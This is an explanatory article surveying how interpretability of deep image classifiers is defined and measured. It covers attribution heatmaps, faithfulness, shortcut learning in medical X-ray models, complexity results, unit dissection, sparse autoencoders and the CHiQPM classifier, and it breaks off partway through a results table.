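# How interpretability is measured and claimed for deep learning classifiers

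## What is a deep classifier, and what would make its output interpretable?

A deep learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes through a long series of calculations, using numbers set by training on labelled examples. Hospitals use them to look for disease in X-rays, and phone apps use them to identify bird species in photographs. Anyone with the program can inspect every number in it, but there are too many to follow. Interpretability researchers therefore try to build classifiers that people can follow, or to compute explanations for those they can't. In this field, an explanation is any output that is supposed to show why a classifier gave its answer, such as a coloured overlay on the image or a written sentence.

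### From pixels to a probability

VGG-16 is an image network from 2014 that is simple by present standards and appears in many interpretability papers. Its input might be a photograph of a northern cardinal, a red songbird with a pointed crest and a black face, on a snowy branch. The photograph enters as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results, so the sum is large wherever the pixels match the pattern in the grid. The sums for all positions form a new, cruder picture called a feature map. Each later layer does the same to the feature maps from the layer before it. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and late layers respond to something more like parts of objects. Nobody chose these patterns; they came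 from training, which repeatedly adjusted the weights in whatever direction reduced the errors on labelled photographs.

The last of these sliding ("convolutional") layers outputs 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions, and the remaining layers reduce them to one raw score per class, the logit. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the same division for image classifiers in general, with a backbone that extracts features and a classifier head that turns them into an answer. They note that most interpretability research concerns the features and the head. Work on the backbone, where most of the computation happens, is still at an early stage.

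A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores $y$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, and the network gives scores of 5 to northern cardinal, 3 to summer tanager and 2 to house finch. Softmax converts these to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The probability of 0.84 gives some indication of whether the answer is right, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gave that answer, because the formula doesn't include how the network produced the scores. One network might reach 0.84 because of the crest and the black face. Another might reach it because of the snow, if most of the cardinals in its training set were photographed in winter.

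### Five explanations of the same cardinal

The most familiar kind of explanation is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the answer. An attribution drawn over an image is called a heatmap, or a saliency map in many papers. For the cardinal photograph, the heatmap might show red over the head and crest.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, gets its heatmap from the last convolutional layer. It computes how much the cardinal's raw score $y^c$ would change if each feature map $A^k$ became slightly stronger, and averages this over the map's $Z$ positions to get one weight per map. It then adds the maps together in proportion to their weights and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of "cardinal":

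$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the photograph, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Grad-CAM heatmaps therefore look like soft blobs, which can show where a bird's head is but not the edge of its bill.

A second option is to explain the output with a list of concepts, which are named properties such as "red body" or "pointed crest", each with a number beside it. Some methods measure how much an ordinary trained network depends on a concept that the user supplies. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts the concepts first, then predicts the class from those alone.

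A prototype explanation compares the picture with others, as in "this crest resembles the crest in that training photograph". Prototype classifiers use such comparisons to make their decisions. A looser version, described by Lipton (2016) in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, works with any network. It retrieves the training examples whose internal features in the network are nearest to those of the new photograph.

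*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which explains a classifier's output using a simpler stand-in model. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It records the classifier's probability for each copy, then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph to which Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. The guitar was acoustic, and the patches that supported "electric guitar" included the fretboard. They found this reassuring because the mistake seemed reasonable.

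Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all use the same kind of stand-in, a sum with one number per feature. Their own version, SHAP, sets each number to the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose an image has two features, bird and background, and the classifier gives "cardinal" a score of 0.10 with both hidden, 0.50 with only the bird visible, 0.20 with only the background visible, and 0.84 with both visible. The bird adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.64 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.52. The background adds 0.10 or 0.34, so its value is 0.22. The two values sum to 0.74, which equals the rise from 0.10 to 0.84.

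Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of sharing out the credit meets three conditions at once. The numbers must add up to the output, a feature that is missing must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes must not get a smaller number. The proof leaves open what "hidden" should mean for part of a photograph. Their usual shortcut assumes that features are independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels plainly aren't. And fifty patches have more than a quadrillion subsets, so in practice SHAP values for images are estimates. (LIME and SHAP are stand-in models by method, but what they hand the viewer is an attribution, so for images they usually end up as heatmaps too.)

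The last of the five is a written reason, such as "This is a northern cardinal because it has a red crest, a black face and a stout orange bill." It is the easiest to read, but Lipton pointed out that a text generator trained to reproduce people's explanations may not describe the decision at all, however sensible it sounds. The sentence about the cardinal could describe the bird correctly, as a field guide would, without any connection to how the network reached its answer.

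### What counts as interpretable

Whether any of this makes VGG-16 interpretable depends on the definition. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model. Post-hoc explanations can be text, pictures, similar examples or local approximations, and they need not reveal the model's mechanism.

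Transparency comes in three forms. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person could take the input and the weights and work through every step to the answer in reasonable time. VGG-16 needs around 15 billion multiplications per photograph, so at one per second a single photograph would take nearly five centuries. Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Pixels meet this requirement, but a single weight in the ninth layer doesn't. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether there is a proof that it always settles on one solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, but Lipton knew of nothing comparable for deep networks.

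The network therefore lacks all three forms of transparency. But a linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, is also too complex for anyone to work through, and Lipton thought it could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concluded that any claim about interpretability has to fix a specific definition first. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by the three forms, while calling interpretability an ill-defined concept. In experiments with people, simulatability now usually means how well a person who sees an explanation can predict the classifier's answers.

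Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or to lay it out, "in understandable terms to a human". With a human in the definition, the natural test is to go and ask some, and they set out three levels of evaluation:

- **Real task, real experts.** Ornithologists use the bird classifier in a survey, and the researchers check whether explanations help them catch its misidentifications.
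- **Simplified task, lay people.** Volunteers see a photograph and an explanation, and guess what the classifier answered, whether or not that answer was right. This is forward simulation.
- **No people.** A computer calculates a score that stands in for quality, such as how few patches the explanation needs.

Metrics from the last level are now often called functional metrics. This level requires by far the fewest resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim said it suits cases where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or score in question. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments would be unethical.

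Nearly a decade on, definitions are still scarce. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model go through 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanations were meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study. (The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample of 25 answers, so these figures are rough.)

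The vocabulary is also unsettled. Wan and colleagues report that some studies reserve "explainability" for post-hoc methods and "interpretability" for models built to be understood, but they treat the two terms as equivalent because most papers do. Moshkovitz and colleagues insist on the difference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) defines seven terms. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) treats interpretation as what the reader does with an explanation after receiving it. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) attributes the disagreement to intuitions that differ between disciplines. VGG-16 with a Grad-CAM heatmap can therefore count as interpretable in one paper but only as explained in another.

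The longer labels "interpretable by design" and "post-hoc explanation" avoid most of the confusion. A classifier is interpretable by design if its structure makes it compute its answer through steps meant to be readable by people. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a classifier that was not built to provide one.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Neither label covers whether an explanation is true, which matters most if anyone is going to act on it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which papers often conflate with it and which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

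*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) imagines a classifier trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the centre's images carry a small timestamp in one corner. Most of the cancers come from the centre, so the classifier can do well by responding to the timestamp. Suppose the heatmap for a patient from the centre neatly covers a tumour, but painting out the tumour leaves the cancer score unchanged, while erasing the timestamp makes it drop sharply. The heatmap is plausible, because a radiologist would approve of it, but unfaithful, because the classifier relied on the timestamp. A heatmap over the timestamp would have looked absurd, but the hospital needed it to see what the classifier was using.

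Real classifiers can rely on features that are not signs of disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes swapping the left/right markers between an X-ray from a COVID-19 patient and one from a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed significantly more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) examined a well-validated network that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. They used a generative model to replace chosen regions with realistic tissue and recorded how the predicted risk changed. In one patient without cancer, half the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes stuck to the chest. In a patient with cancer, the network correctly predicted a high risk, so checking only its accuracy would not have revealed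 that the nodules contributed practically nothing to the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful viewer could not spot an unfaithful heatmap, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a bird and two heatmaps. If a heatmap highlights the bird, the classifier may have used the bird and the heatmap may be faithful, or both may be faulty and the result just happens to look right. If it highlights an unexpected area, either the classifier or the heatmap is wrong, and the viewer can't tell which.

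Experiments have found faults in both classifiers and heatmaps. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a classifier on images with a marker in one corner, then runs Grad-CAM on images without it. The heatmap still peaks in the empty corner 92% of the time. The textbook attributes this to the classifier's reliance on that corner, though a viewer might well blame Grad-CAM. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that heatmaps could highlight a planted mark, such as a hospital tag on a hand X-ray, even when the classifier did not rely on it.

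In the best-known success for heatmaps, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its answers to 27 graduate students. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. That is a large effect, but the students had no way to check the explanation, while the researchers could tell it was right because they had trained the classifier to use snow.

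A plausible heatmap isn't good evidence that the classifier's answer is correct. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how well a heatmap's concentration on the chest separated correct positive calls from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a convolutional network at the hospital that supplied its training data, the heatmaps scored 0.484, while the network's own confidence (the distance between its raw score and the decision threshold) scored 0.646. On X-rays from Vietnam, the heatmaps scored 0.618 and confidence scored 0.685. The heatmap scores are poor for something hospitals are supposed to use as a safeguard, although a radiologist looking at the heatmaps might do better, because concentration on the chest is a weak test of plausibility.

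Even a helpful explanation may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation is possible, because anything simpler than the model has to leave something out. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and kind of input, than keep proving that individual methods are not perfectly faithful.

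## Why are deep classifiers so often reported to lack interpretability?

Papers that apply deep classifiers often state that such models lack interpretability, usually just before proposing a remedy, and tend to treat this as common knowledge. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), an astronomy paper, refers to the "uninterpretable mess of neuron activations" in a network layer. The phrase appears in a description of a tool for interpreting those activations, and no measurement accompanies it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more specific reason, that one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, but only as background to its analysis of an aircraft classifier. Wan and colleagues write that most models not designed for interpretability are black boxes because their structure is too complex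 to follow, and cite another survey, from 2022, for this claim.

The claim that deep classifiers lack interpretability may still be true. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call it folklore and look for a mathematical counterpart. Other researchers have shown people what the units inside a network respond to and recorded how much those people understood. Both kinds of work support the claim in part, though some of the supposedly interpretable alternatives also do poorly.

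### Why the arithmetic is hard to follow

The most obvious obstacle to interpreting deep classifiers is their size. VGG-16, for example, has about 138 million weights. These weights also can't be read one at a time, like entries in a telephone directory, because a single weight in the middle of a network means very little by itself.

One reason is that networks often spread a feature over many units. A unit, or neuron, is one of the outputs of a layer, and in a convolutional layer "unit" usually means a whole feature map. The response to a cardinal's crest might be a pattern across forty feature maps, none of which responds only to crests. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) note in *Network Dissection* that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

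A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. In CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions, one neuron fires for both cellphones and rulers (Pach et al., 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*). Someone who knows only that this neuron is active can't tell which of the two is in the picture.

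A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent three features of a bird. Red plumage sets the units to (1, 0), stripes set them to (0, 1), and spots set them to (0.7, 0.7). The first unit now responds to both red plumage and spots. Later layers can usually tell the two apart from both units together, but a red bird with stripes gives (1, 1), which looks like a very spotty bird. Superposition works well as long as the features rarely occur together. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that neurons can also become polysemantic incidentally, and that even a network with random weights may contain polysemantic neurons.

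The last obstacle is that the layers are non-linear. In a linear model, red plumage adds the same amount to the cardinal score in every photograph. Now take a unit that computes

$$h = \max(0,\; r + c - 1)$$

where $r$ is 1 if the bird is red and $c$ is 1 if it has a crest. If there is no crest, changing $r$ from 0 to 1 leaves $h$ at zero. If there is a crest, the same change raises $h$ from 0 to 1. The question "how much does red matter?" has no single answer for this unit, and VGG-16 stacks millions of such calculations on top of one another. Attribution methods have to choose which answer to report: SHAP gives an average, and Grad-CAM a local slope.

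### How long a computer needs to explain an answer

These reasons suggest that networks will be hard to interpret, but they don't show how much harder than other models. Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer certain questions about them. A linear model adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which no path repeats a question. (A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin.) The third kind is a multilayer network with the usual non-linear units. To simplify the mathematics, all features and outputs are yes or no.

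A linear model can illustrate two of the questions. Suppose it adds 3 points for a red body, 2 for a crest, 2 for a black face and 1 for snow, and classifies a photograph as "cardinal" if the total is at least 5. A photograph with all four features scores 8.

The first question is what smallest change would flip the answer. Removing the red body leaves 5 points, which is still enough for a cardinal. Removing the crest as well leaves 3, which is too few, so the smallest change is removing two features. The second question is what the smallest sufficient reason is, meaning the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer whatever the others are. A red body and a crest are enough because they make 5 points. In both cases the computer only has to sort the features by importance and work down the list.

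No such shortcut is known for networks in general. If the answer depends on how features combine, the computer may have to try the combinations, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to change ten features out of a thousand. The full results of Barceló and colleagues are as follows:

| Question about one answer | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
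| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists consider manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly confirm a "no", here by using one input that breaks the supposed reason, but there is no known quick way to confirm every "yes". The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is harder still, because even checking a proposed solution is difficult. #P is the class for counting problems, and theorists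 believe it is harder than all of these. These comparisons rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe.

The network is in the hardest class in every row, which supports the folklore. But some questions are also hard for the models usually called interpretable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, and counting exactly is as hard for a linear model as for a network. Barceló and colleagues also prove that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. Whether the decision tree or the linear model is more interpretable depends on the question.

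They also compared networks of different depths, which required a finer theory of hardness because all the results in the table already hold for networks with only a few layers. Under a further assumption about that theory, and a limit on how many digits each weight may have, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This gives some support to the view that depth itself makes networks less interpretable, but it doesn't show whether the problem is harder for, say, 10 layers than for 6.

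These results describe the worst case for a whole class of models. Answering questions about a particular trained network might be much easier than for the hardest network of its size. A sufficient reason must also hold for every possible setting of the other features, including combinations that no real photograph contains. Later, *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the difficulty of explanations restricted to realistic inputs, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) studies explanations that need only hold with a certain probability. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends the analysis to groups of models that produce a joint prediction.

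### Is a huge linear model any easier to read?

Lipton's objection about huge linear models and very deep trees seems right if reading a model means taking in all of it. A linear classifier for VGG-16 inputs would have one weight for each of the 150,528 numbers in an input. A computer can find its smallest sufficient reason almost instantly by sorting, but that reason might be a list of 40,000 pixel values. The complexity results measure how long a computer takes to find a reason, not how long a person takes to read it. Barceló and colleagues accept this kind of limit and say their notion of interpretability isn't definitive.

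The objection is weaker for questions about a single answer. Nobody could read a whole tree with a million endpoints, but if the tree is balanced, each answer takes only about twenty yes-or-no questions, which a person can check. Some of those questions may be irrelevant to the answer, and finding the shortest reason for it is the NP-complete problem in the table. A tree whose paths run to hundreds of questions loses this advantage. In a linear model, each weight has the same effect on every input, so understanding one weight reveals something about all of the model's answers. This helps a doctor if the weight belongs to a feature such as age or blood pressure, but hardly at all if it belongs to a single pixel.

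It would therefore be fairer to say that deep classifiers are less interpretable than small trees, and than linear models whose inputs mean something to the reader. Few would dispute this, but it is a much narrower claim than "deep models lack interpretability". It is also little help for raw photographs, where the inputs are not meaningful to start with.

### Do single units mean anything?

The most direct way to test whether a network is an uninterpretable mess is to examine its units and see how many make sense. Bau and colleagues automated this for convolutional networks. They assembled a large set of images in which people had labelled the pixels with concepts, such as "lamp", "leg", "striped" or "red". For each unit they found the level of activity that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time, and marked every region of every image where it went above that level. They then measured how well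 the marked regions $M_k$ for unit $k$ matched the labelled regions $L_c$ for concept $c$, adding up over all images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected. The threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

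They also asked people to judge labels for the units of AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise scenes. Raters agreed with a human-written label for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Among those units, raters accepted the automatic label for 71%, against 91% for the human one. In the first layer, raters agreed on 57 of 96 units and accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. So roughly three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer made some sense to people, which is a high share for a model supposed to be a black box.

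One of their experiments tested whether it is meaningful to look at single units. They replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them (mathematically, a rotation). A network can undo the rotation in its next layer, so its answers stay exactly the same, but the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. Two classifiers can therefore have identical accuracy and very different interpretability scores, which counts against the idea that accuracy always requires giving up interpretability. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, concludes that the units are significantly more interpretable than would be expected if the axes were chosen at random.

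The method can only find concepts that somebody has labelled, so a unit that responds to a sensible concept nobody has labelled scores badly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided labels and tested people's understanding directly. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The team tested 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

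None of the nine networks tested was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, though newer networks might be expected to do better because a bigger network has more units to represent its features. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. Participants scored around 80% on all of them, and did slightly worse on the newest designs.

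Even the 80% overstates how well people could predict a unit's ordinary behaviour, because the standard task tested only whether they could recognise extreme cases. Its two photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When the team chose slightly less extreme photographs, from the top and bottom 1%, scores fell steeply for the two networks they retested. When the example images were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, scores fell almost to chance.

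Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) have since cast doubt on the task itself in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the task for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images of middling activation that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because they could still rule out whichever photograph resembled the least activating examples. ResNet-50 had done better in the original experiment, by 83% to 80%, but it does worse when each network is measured against its own baseline. The small differences between networks in the 2023 results therefore mean little. The control doesn't support the idea that scale helps, and it suggests that people understood the units even less than their scores implied.

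### Looking for better units with sparse autoencoders

Superposition is another possible reason for those low scores. If it is real, the features exist as directions that span many units, so single units are the wrong things to test. Researchers have to find those directions first, and since about 2023 the most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, which was first developed for language models and then applied to vision.

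An autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns the activations $v$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $v$ from that list. In the simplest version, training minimises the error plus a penalty for using many non-zero numbers:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert v - \hat{v}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

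Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, $b$ is an offset, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example of two units and three features, a photograph of a spotted bird gave (0.7, 0.7). A successful autoencoder would have three outputs and represent this bird as "spots" instead of as some red and some stripes. The formula has no term for human concepts, but researchers hope that people will understand the sparse features.

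Early results for vision were encouraging. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it more strongly. In CLIP, the best ordinary neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder unit scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and design. Even when the autoencoder was no wider than the original layer, about 90% of its units scored higher than the original neurons. The team also showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two sets had very different scores. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports valid and interpretable features across several types of vision model.

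The autoencoder accounted for only 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's activations at the setting Pach and colleagues preferred. Any feature that the classifier uses but the autoencoder fails to reproduce won't appear in the explanation.

Newer networks also haven't looked more interpretable when studied with better units. Colin and colleagues extracted autoencoder features from six vision networks and replaced the old multiple-choice task with one in which participants studied images and heatmaps for a feature, then clicked where they thought it would appear in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a standard network trained on labelled images scored 86. Four more recent "foundation models" of similar size, which learned from much broader data, scored between 71 and 80. The foundation models also did worse when participants described the features in words instead.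 The comparison may be a little unfair to them, since the team chose features that mattered for ImageNet classes, which suits a network trained with class labels. Even so, the result agrees with that of Zimmermann and colleagues, who used different units and a different task.

Features confined to a small part of the image were easier for people to understand. The rank correlation between locality and these scores was 0.91 across the six networks, though six is a small number to draw a general rule from. Accuracy didn't predict the scores. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately.

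### Would a random autoencoder do as well?

People may understand a feature that the network doesn't use, and an autoencoder could produce features that look interpretable but reveal nothing about the network. One way to check is to compare the trained autoencoder with an untrained one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. They made the data by mixing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth found 43%.

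They then used real language models and either froze parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to their starting values. The best of these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. These experiments used language models rather than classifiers, and the restricted autoencoders could still learn in the parts that weren't frozen. Even so, an autoencoder clearly didn't need to find real features to get the scores that people had taken as evidence of them.

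In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check for vision on CLIP, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The similarity score of Pach and colleagues, averaged over units, barely differed between the three. This is probably because CLIP already places similar images close together, so even a random direction picks out images that look alike. The score was designed to rank single units, so averaging it is a somewhat harsh test. On another measure, of how well an autoencoder preserves which images are neighbours, the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones.

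Klotz and colleagues' own measures did distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. The first matches units to attributes that people have labelled in photographs, such as a bird's belly pattern. The second uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image generator changes a bird's solid breast to a spotted one, and the test checks whether the units matched to "spotted" switch on. The second score was nearly zero for untrained and random autoencoders, so the trained ones do seem to have learned something about birds. But they still recovered much less than a simple classifier could when trained on the same activations. For one common design, larger autoencoders also matched the labels better but responded worse to the edited images, which suggests that some of the matches were coincidences.

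Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using a language model as a stand-in for a person. The model read captions of image patches together with a unit's activations, guessed what the unit responded to, then used the guess to predict activations on new patches. Every autoencoder explained at least 89% of the variation in its network's activations, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged between 0.02 and 0.43. The captions may explain some of the failure, since they lose a lot of visual detail, and the check against human participants used only 14 images. Even so, it is hard to take these results as evidence that the networks had become interpretable.

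Sparse autoencoders show that a network contains more understandable structure than its raw units suggest, but a random baseline can match many of the scores people have used as evidence of this. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes treating the features as hypotheses and testing them by changing them and observing what the model does. That seems the right approach, and it applies equally to features that look sensible.

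### The shortcuts nobody noticed

Much of this matters in practice because a classifier can be highly accurate without relying on sensible evidence. Two well-known cases from the 2010s did much to convince people of this.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported on networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, so a network could predict pneumonia well just by identifying the hospital. A network could identify the hospital nearly perfectly, partly from a metal token that technicians placed in the corner of the image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the pneumonia classifier scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 at a third hospital. The standard test, which uses held-out images from the original hospitals, would not have exposed the problem. The chest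 electrodes in the Sybil audit suggest that classifiers still rely on clues like these.

In the other case, from 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that did well on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in the corner, and the classifier had learned to use it to identify horses. It no longer recognised the horse after the researchers removed the tag, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse.

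The horse classifier was a linear model applied to thousands of image statistics known as Fisher vectors, not a deep network, although people often cite it as a warning about deep learning. Anyone could have read its weights, but each weight applied to a statistic with no obvious meaning, so reading them would not have revealed the copyright tag.

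## What does a paper that claims state-of-the-art interpretability actually measure?

One way to avoid weights as unreadable as the horse classifier's is to build a classifier that bases its decisions on a short list of features people might recognise. Papers that propose such classifiers often include a table in which the new design scores as the most interpretable, but those scores need some explanation.

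*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) is worth examining in detail because it reports many measurements, including several on which other classifiers outperform its own.

### Five features for every bird

CHiQPM starts from an ordinary image network such as ResNet-50, whose last layer has 2,048 features. In the ordinary network, every class has a weight for every feature. CHiQPM keeps only 50 features and assigns exactly 5 of them to each class, so the score for class $c$ is a sum of five numbers:

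$$y_c = \sum_{d=1}^{50} w_{c,d}\, f_d, \qquad w_{c,d}\in\{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_{d} w_{c,d} = 5$$

Much of the testing uses CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The team first trains the ordinary network with an extra penalty that pushes its features to respond to different places in the image. An optimisation program then picks the 50 features and assigns them to species, favouring features that correlate strongly with the species. It must also make at least 100 pairs of similar species share four of their five features. Finally, the team fixes the assignment and trains the network further so that the features adapt to it. During this stage, negative feature values become zero, and the feature grounding loss raises all five features of the correct species and lowers the other 45.

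In a smaller version with three features per species, the Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird share two features and differ in the third. The Bronzed Cowbird's third feature responds to its red eye. In one test photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the eye is pale and hard to see, so that feature barely activates, and the classifier returns a set of black birds instead of choosing one. The explanation is appealing and much closer to a field guide than a heatmap is. But the network was given no labels for red eyes, and people named the feature by looking at where it activates.

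### What the numbers reward

Norrenbrock and colleagues call measuring interpretability "an unsolved task" and use several proxy metrics, most of them from their own earlier papers on Q-SENN and QPM, CHiQPM's predecessors. The main results for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs are below. PIP-Net and ProtoPool are prototype classifiers, while the other competing methods reduce an ordinary network to a few features per class, as CHiQPM does.

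| Classifier | Features in total | Features per class | Contrastiveness | Structural grounding | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 74.4 | 34.0 | 57.7 |
| glm-saga | 809 | 5 | 74.0 | 2.5 | 55.4 |
| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 99.5 | 6.7 | 99.2 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 76.7 | 13.9 | 24.5 |
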